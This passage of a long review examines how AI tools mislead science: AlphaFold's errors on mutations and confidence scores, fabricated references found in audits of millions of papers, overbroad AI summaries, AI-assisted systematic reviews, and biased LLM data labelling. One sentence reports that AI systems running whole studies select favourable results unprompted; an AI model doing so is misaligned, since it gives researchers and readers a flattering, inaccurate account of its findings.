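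Most of the mutations changed the structure very little. Across all the mutations, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes at the mutated site was about 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the mutations that changed the structure most, it was about 0.2. The correlation was higher, at 0.75, before the team allowed for ordinary variation among structures of the normal protein. That variation predicted the measured differences about as well as AlphaFold 3 did, so the 0.75 is weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of mutations.

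This is stronger evidence than the 200-protein study, and it points to a systematic error. AlphaFold 3 tends to predict a structure close to that of the normal protein, so it will tend to miss damage more often than it predicts damage that isn't there.

Biologists can use AlphaFold more safely to study mutations by predicting only the normal protein's structure and giving it to a separate program that estimates how a mutation affects stability. The structural biologists' assessment tested this on 2,648 mutations and found that such programs did about as well with AlphaFold 2 models as with experimental structures. But even a perfect structure would not reveal every harmful mutation. The sickle cell mutation makes haemoglobin molecules clump together, which may not be visible in the structure of one molecule.

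Errors in predicted mutant structures are well documented. Both studies examined the predictions, not the conclusions other researchers drew from them, so they do not show how often a biologist has called a harmful mutation safe because of AlphaFold.

### Starting models for experiments

When crystallographers start from a prediction, its errors could carry over into a structure that others will treat as measured. Terwilliger and colleagues' maps suggest that good data prevent this. The team used AlphaFold to produce the maps, but many of the side chains AlphaFold predicted still did not match them. A crystallographer who compared the prediction with the map could see the errors and correct them.

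Coarse experimental data give less protection against errors in a predicted structure. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe how researchers assembled most of the nuclear pore complex, a very large structure that controls traffic in and out of the cell nucleus, by fitting AlphaFold models into electron microscope maps with a resolution of 12 to 23 Å. Such maps can show where each protein sits but not where its atoms are, so the atomic detail came from the predictions. Anyone who later takes an atom's position from a structure like this is relying on AlphaFold, even though the structure counts as experimental.

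The case for harm here rests on how the method works, not on a documented error. Predictions have also helped correct experimental structures. Kovalevskiy and colleagues mention a published structure in which the amino acids appeared to be shifted along the chain, and a model rebuilt with AlphaFold's help fitted the data well.

### Tools and models built on predictions

Other databases and tools now also use predicted structures. CATH, a database that classifies parts of proteins by their shape, includes AlphaFold predictions from 21 species. Its curators kept only predictions that passed checks on confidence and geometry, and these added 25 new superfamilies. Feldman and colleagues list tools that use AlphaFold's output to estimate how strongly molecules bind or how a mutation affects stability.

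Some protein design programs adjust an amino acid sequence step by step until AlphaFold's network predicts the structure that the designer wants. This can produce sequences that get the desired prediction only because the network is wrong about them. Feldman and colleagues cite designs that looked well folded on the computer but failed to fold or work in the laboratory. But designers normally make and test their proteins, so they find these failures quickly.

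Training a new model on predictions would carry more risk. The AlphaFold Database has about a thousand times as many structures as experiments have produced, which is attractive to a developer with too little data. But the new model would learn AlphaFold's errors as if they were measurements. If it were trained on predicted structures of mutant proteins, for example, it would learn that mutations rarely change a protein's shape. Testing it on more AlphaFold predictions would not expose the problem, because the test structures would share the same errors. DeepECtransformer similarly scored well against labels that other programs had assigned.

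Researchers have argued that predicted structures could cause this harm, but have not yet documented it. Feldman and colleagues warn that tools built on AlphaFold may inherit its limits, but they tested only AlphaFold and ESMFold, another structure predictor, not the tools built on them. To document the harm, researchers would need to train the same model with and without predicted structures and check both versions against new experimental results.

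### Do confidence scores make reliance safe?

The confidence scores are informative. Terwilliger and colleagues found that error rates rise steadily as pLDDT falls, and DeepMind's own analysis found that pLDDT was equally likely to be too high or too low. Predicted aligned error is also useful. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a project to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, where keeping only designs with a low predicted error between the two proteins raised the success rate eightfold to thirtyfold.

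A score that is right on average can still leave a high risk for a particular use. Suppose a drug pocket has a high pLDDT throughout and is lined by ten side chains, each with a 7% chance of clearly contradicting the experimental data, the rate Terwilliger and colleagues found. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in the pocket would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower the chance, but not below 7%.

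Confidence scores are a useful but imperfect guide to whether a predicted ligand position is correct. In the Mac1 test, AlphaFold 3's scores had an AUC of 0.76, so a wrong position would outscore a correct one about a quarter of the time.

The scores are least helpful for questions they were not designed to answer. When Liu and colleagues kept only predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90, AlphaFold 3 did no better on the most disruptive mutations. In Feldman and colleagues' study, AlphaFold 3's overall confidence fell as the damage increased, but at 20% replacement it still averaged 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for high confidence. *CONFIDE* reports a correlation of only 0.03 between pLDDT and the effect of drug-resistance mutations on how tightly the drug fenebrutinib binds to its target protein, BTK.

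Newer versions may give better warnings in some cases. *AlphaFold3*, a review of the system's applications, reports that AlphaFold 2 often predicted an implausible coiled shape with high confidence for artificial proteins made of repeated sequences. AlphaFold 3 predicted that shape less often and with lower confidence. But AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts orderly structure in regions that have none. EMBL-EBI says this is rare and such regions usually have a pLDDT well below 50.

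Discarding everything with a low score also discards some good predictions. About 42% of residues in the human proteome have a pLDDT below 70. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) found low-scoring parts of a protein complex that closely matched the experimental structure. Such matches are hard to confirm. The study identified 551 human proteins with a long low-scoring stretch that looked well folded, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered enough of the low-scoring residues to check.

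The scores also help only people who read them correctly. AlphaFold 2 stores pLDDT in the file column where an experimental structure has its B-factor, which measures the uncertainty in an atom's position. A higher pLDDT means more confidence, so a program that read pLDDT values as B-factors would treat the most reliable regions as the least reliable. The main crystallography packages now convert the values when they import a prediction, but older or home-made software may not.

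## Literature tools that invent, miss or distort sources

Scientists also use AI to find, summarise and cite papers. Some of the resulting errors are much easier to check than a predicted protein structure. A reader can usually find out in a minute or two whether a cited paper exists, so researchers have been able to count fabricated references across millions of papers. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim attached to it takes longer, and working out which papers a tool missed takes longer still.

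### How a language model invents a reference

A language model generates text in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text so far. It has learned the format of references from the vast number in its training text. A famous paper's reference appears there many times, and the model can often reproduce it exactly. For an obscure topic, the likeliest continuation may mix details from several papers, such as the surname of someone who works on the subject, a title built from its usual terms, and a journal that publishes such work. This process doesn't check whether any single paper has all these features.

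Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a reference to his own work whose title resembled that of his 2021 preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. He had never formally published the preprint, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal. Its DOI, the code that identifies a publication, did not lead to the preprint.

Models invent fewer references on well-covered subjects. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a test in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references on settled scientific topics were fabricated. The same bias toward familiar material affects the names in fake references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that real researchers named in fake references had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

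Demanding more references may make the problem worse. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while prompts without such requirements more often produced unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a model that must supply a reference but has no real one to give can only make one up.

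A model connected to a search engine can avoid inventing references by copying the details from a record it has retrieved. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, attributes almost all fabricated references to general-purpose chatbots that do not look anything up. Zhao and colleagues suspect that newer search and research tools also contributed, because the steepest rise began in mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT's release. But they did not observe which tools researchers had used for the affected papers.

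### Two audits of millions of papers

Topaz and colleagues published the first of two large audits as a letter to *The Lancet* in 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they examined nearly 2.5 million papers listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They could check 97.1 million references, and used AI to tell fabricated references from real ones with abbreviated titles or other formatting faults.

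They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's article gives 4,406 references, apparently because two digits were swapped.) One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN). The rest were a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a journal archive. The team searched two large publication databases for each cited title and found 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and correct titles that their software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

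Some real references remain unmatched after all these steps, and Zhao and colleagues did not try to identify them individually. They measured the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use and treated it as the normal error rate. They used the increase since then as their estimate of fabrication.

| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
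|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 depends on the trends up to August having continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, so published journal articles contained more of the fabricated references than preprints did.

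### Why the totals differ

The two audits' totals are 4,046 fabricated references over about three years and 146,932 in a single year. The second audit covers more fields, but that explains only part of the difference. The papers Topaz and colleagues audited had about 39 checkable references each, and affected papers had an average of 1.4 fabricated references. At the early 2026 rate of one affected paper in 277, about one reference in 7,500 was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' figure for biomedical journals is one in 370, a rate 20 times as high.

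The audits also counted different things. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references they judged to be fabricated. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that the team had excluded about 23% of references because they had no working identifier, and argued that the most blatant fakes are probably in that group. The same commenter found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for references whose authors included both a "J. Doe" and a "J. Smith".

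Zhao and colleagues' method would also count the effect of anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as more citations to obscure online documents. They found more fabricated references in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44, which suggests that AI is a major cause but does not show that it accounts for the whole increase. However, they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so they would have missed a fake that other authors had copied. They consider their estimate a lower bound.

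The true number is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but the trend is much better established. Two teams using different methods both found a steep rise starting in mid-2024.

### Real references that look fake

A reference can fail an automated check because the checker made a mistake. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI and reported that 17% were "phantoms" that could not be traced to any publication. İlter's own breakdown of the 939 phantoms supports a much lower figure:

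- 737 were real papers whose details the software had garbled when it extracted the text from a PDF.
- 154 had a DOI that led nowhere. In at least 33 of these, the DOI had been cut short, probably also during extraction.
- 48 resembled no known publication and were classed as probable inventions. They make up 0.9% of all the references.

Even the 48 are uncertain, because the databases İlter searched do not include every book, report and web page. İlter also did not compare the results with papers written before language models, so the study cannot show how many of the faults came from AI.

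İlter bases a forecast on the 17% figure. If each generation of papers copies its references from the last and loses 17% of the valid ones, half of all references will be invalid after 3.7 generations. At 0.9%, the same formula gives about 80 generations.

Because fakes are rare, even an accurate checker can flag more real references than fake ones. Suppose a checker catches every fake and wrongly flags 1% of real references. At the PubMed Central rate of 0.27%, it would flag 270 fakes and about 1,000 real references in every 100,000. A journal that rejected papers because of these flags would mostly punish honest authors, so a person needs to check each flagged reference.

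The databases are also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. A checker that looks up a fake title and finds such an entry may accept the cited paper as real.

### What reviewers and publishers caught

An estimated 78.8% of fabricated references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected submissions and found that their rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times that of accepted papers, although the moderators were not specifically checking references.

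Peer review removed even fewer fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Prestigious journals also published fabricated references. Rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no clear pattern among the rest.

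Fabricated citations can get through peer review because reviewers rarely look up every reference. Samsonau (2026) notes in *sciwrite-lint* that a typical paper has dozens of citations and that a careful reviewer reads at most a handful of the cited works in full. The company GPTZero found 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, even though three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

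Most affected papers contain only one or two fake references among many real ones, but some contain many more. A librarian discovered that 12 of the 14 references in a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article about mental health after bowel surgery did not exist, Retraction Watch reported. The author said the list had been submitted by mistake, then supplied a second list with more nonexistent sources and a third with real ones.

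By the time of the audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified. Many of the papers were recent and the audit had not yet been published, so the figure mainly shows that publishers were not finding fake references on their own. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers back to their authors if they contain suspect references, and usually rejects papers in which more than a small proportion of the references are suspect. PLOS said it was exploring automated screening across all its journals.

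Editors and integrity researchers disagree about whether to retract a published paper that contains a fabricated reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that any such paper should be retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. David Resnik, of the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on whether the reference supports the paper's results. Topaz agrees with Resnik and would correct a paper with one or two incidental fakes. A correction removes the false entry, but an author who cited a nonexistent paper cannot have read it, which is a reason to check the other references too.

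### Whether fabricated references are disappearing

In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline probably refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

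In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated references. Queen and Zou classify the finding as expired, meaning that by September 2026 the effect had fallen to a fifth of its original size or less. Some models still invent references.

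This is good evidence that the problem is largely solved in the best current models on ordinary topics. It is consistent with the audits, because a paper published in January 2026 may have been written with a model from mid-2025 or earlier. Improvements in models will take time to show up in journals.

Authors also do not always use the best models. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that the rate at which free and cheap models fabricate legal citations is probably not falling. Law is a different field, but scientists use free models too. Queen and Zou found that errors on niche subjects had lessened but not disappeared.

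The number of new fakes should therefore fall, though no audit has yet measured a fall in published papers. Fakes already in print will remain unless someone removes them.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

Checking that references exist can't detect real papers cited for claims they don't support. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are a bigger problem than fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their own audit.

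People often misrepresent the sources they cite. Samsonau cites a 2017 review by Mogull, which combined 15 studies and estimated that 14.5% of citations misrepresent their source (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 18.6%). Most of these errors were major, meaning that the source didn't support the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. Samsonau also cites an analysis of copied misprints, which concluded that authors copy 70 to 90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original.

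An AI tool that misrepresented one source in ten would therefore be no worse than the existing literature. Petrova (2026), writing for the news site PsyPost, reports that about 11% of the claims in Google's AI summaries lack support in the sources they cite. This figure is not comparable to Mogull's slightly higher rate for human authors. Google's summaries answer everyday questions from web pages, while Mogull's figure concerns scientific papers, and the researchers used different standards of support.

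A fairer comparison gives people and a tool the same questions. Asai and colleagues did this in *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (2026), which introduced OpenScholar, a system that searches about 45 million papers before answering. Its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, whereas GPT-4o without a search tool fabricated most of its citations. Experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by other experts about half the time, and about 70% of the time when OpenScholar used GPT-4o to write its answers.

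An AI tool can do more damage than a careless author even if both make errors at the same rate. Two authors who misread a paper will often misread it in different ways, but thousands of people who ask the same tool about it may all get the same misreading, which then becomes a systematic error in the literature.

### Broader conclusions and retracted papers

A summary can misrepresent a paper without containing a plainly false statement. For example, if a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 80 adults with arthritis, writing that the drug "reduces pain in arthritis patients" turns a result about those 80 people into a general claim.

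*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. Most of the models tended to broaden the conclusions, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

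The study's most quoted figure, that models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, applies to three of the ten models: DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), which warns about distorted evidence, broadens the finding by citing it as a result about language models in general. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

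Summaries that broaden the conclusions of trials err in the same direction, so someone who reads a hundred of them will think that treatments work for more kinds of people than the trials included.

If a journal retracts a paper after a model has been trained on it, the model's answers won't reflect the retraction unless it looks this up. The cancer microbiome study was cited hundreds of times in the four years before its retraction, so it could have entered training data as a sound result.

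Chauhan describes two tests. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other known problems, and none of the reports mentioned these retractions or problems. The other tested three chatbots on 93 retracted articles about stem cells, and the chatbots used 84 of them in their answers. Both tests used models that are now old. Missing a retraction is also one of the easier faults to correct, because a tool can search Retraction Watch's database of more than 60,000 retractions.

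### AI tools for systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question and assess them all by rules they set in advance. They search several databases, screen thousands of records for eligible studies, extract the results and often combine them statistically in a meta-analysis. This can take more than a year, so automating it is attractive.

The strongest results so far are for screening and extraction. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared a system called otto-SR with the usual procedure, in which two people work independently and then resolve their disagreements.

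| Task | otto-SR | Two human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies correctly kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Out of 100 eligible studies, otto-SR would miss about three and the human reviewers about 18. Cao and colleagues then used the system to repeat and update, in two days, 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. In the typical review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies and found two eligible ones that the original authors had probably missed.

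These tools are weaker at searching for studies. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses Using Four Case Studies*, Lau and Golder (2025) ran the AI research tool Elicit on the questions of four published reviews. Elicit found about 40% of the studies that the reviews had included, while the original searches had found about 95%. However, a larger share of Elicit's results were relevant (about 42%, compared with 8% for the original searches), and it found some eligible studies that the original searches had missed.

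These results are compatible because they concern different steps. The screening figures cover only studies that a search has already retrieved. If the search finds 40% of the relevant studies, even perfect screening cannot raise that share. A review team could reasonably let AI screen the results of a conventional search, but should not yet replace that search with a single AI tool.

Both tests used systems from 2025, and current ones are probably better. Turner (2026) points out in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that findings about language models can become outdated while a paper waits in peer review. The tests still show which step to examine. A researcher can spot a badly screened study by reading it, but can't tell from the results that the search missed a study.

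### How real papers can add up to a false consensus

The studies a tool misses matter most when they differ from the ones it finds. Scientists are more likely to write up and publish positive results than null results, in which an expected effect did not appear. This publication bias long predates AI, but Chauhan argues that AI tools can make it worse at each step, even if every paper they cite is real and every summary is accurate.

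Retrieval tools look for text that resembles the question. A question about whether a treatment works is likely to resemble the abstract of a paper reporting that it does. Null results may appear only in the body of a paper, or in an abstract that describes the methods in different words. A language model then turns the retrieved papers into a coherent account, which may omit or play down the exceptions.

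Suppose researchers run 100 studies of a treatment that does nothing, and five find an effect by chance.

| Stage | Positive studies | Null studies | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies carried out | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Published | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Retrieved by the tool | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Mentioned in the summary | 5 | 1 | 83% |

A reader of the summary would conclude that the treatment usually works. Checking the references would not correct this impression, because all six papers exist and the summary reports their findings accurately.

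Chauhan's real example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a supply that runs down with use. Many early experiments supported it, but a large study across several laboratories in 2016 found little evidence for the effect. A tool that retrieved only the earlier work could recommend new treatments based on the theory and cite plenty of genuine papers to support them.

Chauhan measures the bias in a field with a "null result gap", defined as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when retested. In psychology, about 92% of papers report success and about 36% of results held up in a well-known replication project, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan puts it at about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. These are rough figures for fields with unusually well-documented problems.

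Chauhan estimates that an AI system could amplify the gap by a factor of 2.18, calculated by multiplying 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated evaluation. This estimate deserves little weight because Chauhan chose the three factors to be in line with earlier research and did not measure them in any AI system. The retrieval factor is also based partly on evidence that journals publish fewer null results, which the gap already includes. Multiplying the psychology gap by all three factors gives 1.22, which has no clear meaning because a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1.

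The mechanism is still plausible, and researchers have documented some of its parts separately. Nobody has yet compared the evidence an AI tool retrieves with a complete record of the studies on a question, including those with null results. Such a test would be feasible in medicine, where researchers must often register a trial before they know its result.

Two tools that search the same literature will tend to miss the same null results, so a researcher who consults both may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Chauhan also warns that AI-written papers could become evidence for later AI-written papers, making one claim appear to have been confirmed several times, but offers no documented case. Better models would not fully solve the problem of missing null results, because no tool can retrieve a result that nobody recorded.

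### From a review article to a clinical guideline

Doctors rarely read all the trials of a treatment and instead follow guidelines, which rely heavily on reviews. Errors in reviews could therefore affect patients. Topaz and colleagues found that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. The table shows how an error moves along this path.

| Step | Has anyone observed it? |
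|---|---|
| A language model invents a reference or broadens a conclusion | Yes, in many experiments |
| The error enters a published review article | Yes for fabricated references; the two audits did not measure broadened conclusions |
| It survives peer review and stays in print | Yes for fabricated references, according to both audits |
| Other papers repeat it | Partly |
| The authors of a guideline rely on it | Neither audit traced a case |
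| Patients receive the wrong treatment as a result | Neither audit traced a case |

The evidence for the fourth step is ambiguous. Samsonau mentions a study that found the same fabricated reference in 16 separate papers. Their authors may have copied it from one another, as database curators copied the wrong enzyme labels, or a language model may have produced the same plausible reference for several of them.

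Fabricated references have reached official documents. Zhao and colleagues cite a news report about fake citations in a prominent US government report on children's health. The case shows that official review can miss fake citations, but it doesn't show that these ones passed through the scientific literature first.

For a guideline, a review that cites only real studies but misses others or overstates what they found is probably more dangerous than a fabricated reference. Guideline authors have to open a study to use its results, so they will discover if it does not exist. When Cao and colleagues repeated the 12 Cochrane reviews, the updated set of studies made a result statistically significant in two reviews and made one non-significant in a third. Some of those changes came from newer trials, but they show how much a medical conclusion can depend on which studies a search finds.

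## Language models as data labellers in social science

Many social scientists now use language models to label texts, a job that trained assistants used to do. A researcher may want to know, for example, whether one group of users posts more hostile messages than another, or which topics politicians raise before an election. The model labels each text, and the researcher then runs ordinary statistics on the labels.

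In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that used a language model as a measuring instrument, for 50 tasks in total. All but three tasks were labelling, and the results usually fed into the paper's main analysis. For 29 tasks, the papers never defined the concept being measured. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was offensive without saying what counted as offensive. For eight tasks, the papers reported no validation at all. Most of the others compared the model's labels with a reference, usually human labels, but some of these checks were tiny, including one that covered 50 posts out of 68,000.

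Researchers have good reasons to use a model to label data. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 classified political messages on Twitter more accurately and consistently than experts or crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. It also cites research in which models were consistently worse than people at identifying how a text frames an issue.

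### How an accurate labeller creates a false finding

Suppose 20% of posts are truly hostile in each of two groups, A and B. A model catches 90% of the hostile posts in both groups. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts in A and 10% in B, perhaps because people in B use slang that it misreads. The measured rates of hostility are:

A: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%

B: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%

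The model labels 94% of posts correctly in A and 90% in B, yet its labels show a false gap of four percentage points between them. This gap equals the difference between the two false-alarm rates times the share of harmless posts, or 0.05 × 0.80.

A larger sample makes the false gap look more certain. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. With 10,000 posts per group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.22 × 0.78/10,000 + 0.26 × 0.74/10,000), or 0.6 points. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than about two standard errors from zero.

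| Posts per group | Expected gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 points | 1.9 points | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 0.6 points | 6.6 |
| 100,000 | 4 points | 0.2 points | 21 |

A check on 50 posts would probably miss the problem. If half the posts came from each group, about 20 from each would be harmless, and the model would wrongly flag about one from A and two from B.

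Labelling errors that are equally common in both groups make the measured difference between them smaller than the real one. If 20% of posts in group A and 30% in group B are hostile, and the model flags 90% of hostile posts and 10% of harmless ones in each group, the measured rates are 26% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to eight.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared the two kinds of error in a simulation of 10,000 patient records, in which the true logistic regression coefficient for a drug's effect on a side effect was 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other labellers were about 94% accurate, but their mistakes depended on whether the patient had taken the drug, and their estimates of 0.37 and 1.43 were further from the true value.

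*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a labeller with 95% accuracy can still introduce serious bias. In a comparison of two equally large groups, such a labeller could shift the gap by up to ten percentage points if all its mistakes in one group were false alarms and all its mistakes in the other were misses.

### How often model labels change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had trusted labels, mostly assigned by people. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with at least five prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

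The team used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One example is whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The team ran every test with the trusted labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong when it differed from the one based on trusted labels.

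| Labeller | False positive | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Average error in effect size | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | not reported | 53% |

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses for which the trusted labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover those for which they did. The error in effect size is measured only for effects detected in the right direction with the model's labels. The overall risk is the average of the false-positive rate and the combined rate of missed and reversed effects.

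Random labels rarely produce a false positive because they are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's false positive rate was three times as high, which suggests that its mistakes often differed between the groups, as in the example above.

A result counts as significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and some of the wrong conclusions involved results close to that threshold. When the trusted labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels gave a significant result in up to about 70% of cases, even though the two estimates may have differed very little. Errors were also common when the original result was far from the threshold.

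The risk of a wrong conclusion varied widely between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

The 31% does not estimate how many published findings are wrong. Baumann and colleagues chose the hypotheses themselves, and about half compared texts that contained a certain keyword with texts that did not. The overall risk also gives equal weight to cases with and without a real effect, however common each is in actual research. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

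### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

The rates above are for accidental errors, in which a researcher picks one reasonable model and prompt and happens to get a wrong answer. A researcher can also try several combinations and report only the one that gives the desired result. Baumann's team calls both "LLM hacking".

Deliberate hacking was easy. For 94.4% of hypotheses where the trusted labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These figures are high partly because every task had at least 90 combinations to try. But a researcher who used only the seven best models could still have created a false effect in 69.7% of cases and hidden a real one in 68.1%.

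Readers would find this hard to detect, because running the published prompt on the same model would probably give them much the same result.

Researchers usually guard against p-hacking by preregistering, which means publishing their analysis plan before they collect the data. This works less well when the texts and the model already exist, because a researcher can try many prompts in private and then preregister the one that gives the most favourable result. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest preregistering the prompt, the analysis and a rule for choosing the model, then using the first eligible model released afterwards. They note that AI systems that carry out whole studies also select favourable results without anyone telling them to.

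Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which was very unlikely at that date. In the other, they compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day should be lower about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, the team found 67 cases in which a set-up gave a false effect on one model and could be tried on the next. The effect disappeared on the next model in 49 of them (73%). In the team's own preregistered experiment, six of seven false effects disappeared on the first new model.

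This is weaker support than it looks because the threshold for a false effect was low. On the diary task, a model only had to choose the second day 53% of the time to meet it. A coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials, so many of the false effects were probably due to chance and would seldom have recurred anyway. The protocol should still stop people from exploiting chance results, and it adds only a short delay. Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher would have waited about two weeks on average for the next eligible model. The protocol would not remove a bias that old and new models share.

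### Disagreement over whose labels are wrong

Yang and Wang also relabelled the texts from two published studies with eight models and reran the original analyses. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils in the United States, in which trained raters had scored the children's essays. The original effect on social studies essays was 0.44. The effects based on the eight models' scores were also all positive and significant, but they were smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores agreed best with the human raters did not produce the estimate closest to the original effect.

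The second study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in good economic news than in bad. Some models reproduced this finding, but two of the eight gave the opposite result. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) also found that models err in different directions, and warned that a researcher who switches models partway through a project could reverse the conclusion without noticing.

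These comparisons show that the choice of model matters, but they don't always show which answer is right. Crowd workers labelled the Russian news reports, and they make mistakes too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that researchers should stop assuming that the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a human.

The paper's three authors, all PhD students, and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The authors measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the seven studies where people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model, except for one old, small model. In the other seven, it averaged only 0.28 between people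 and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and each of the same models.

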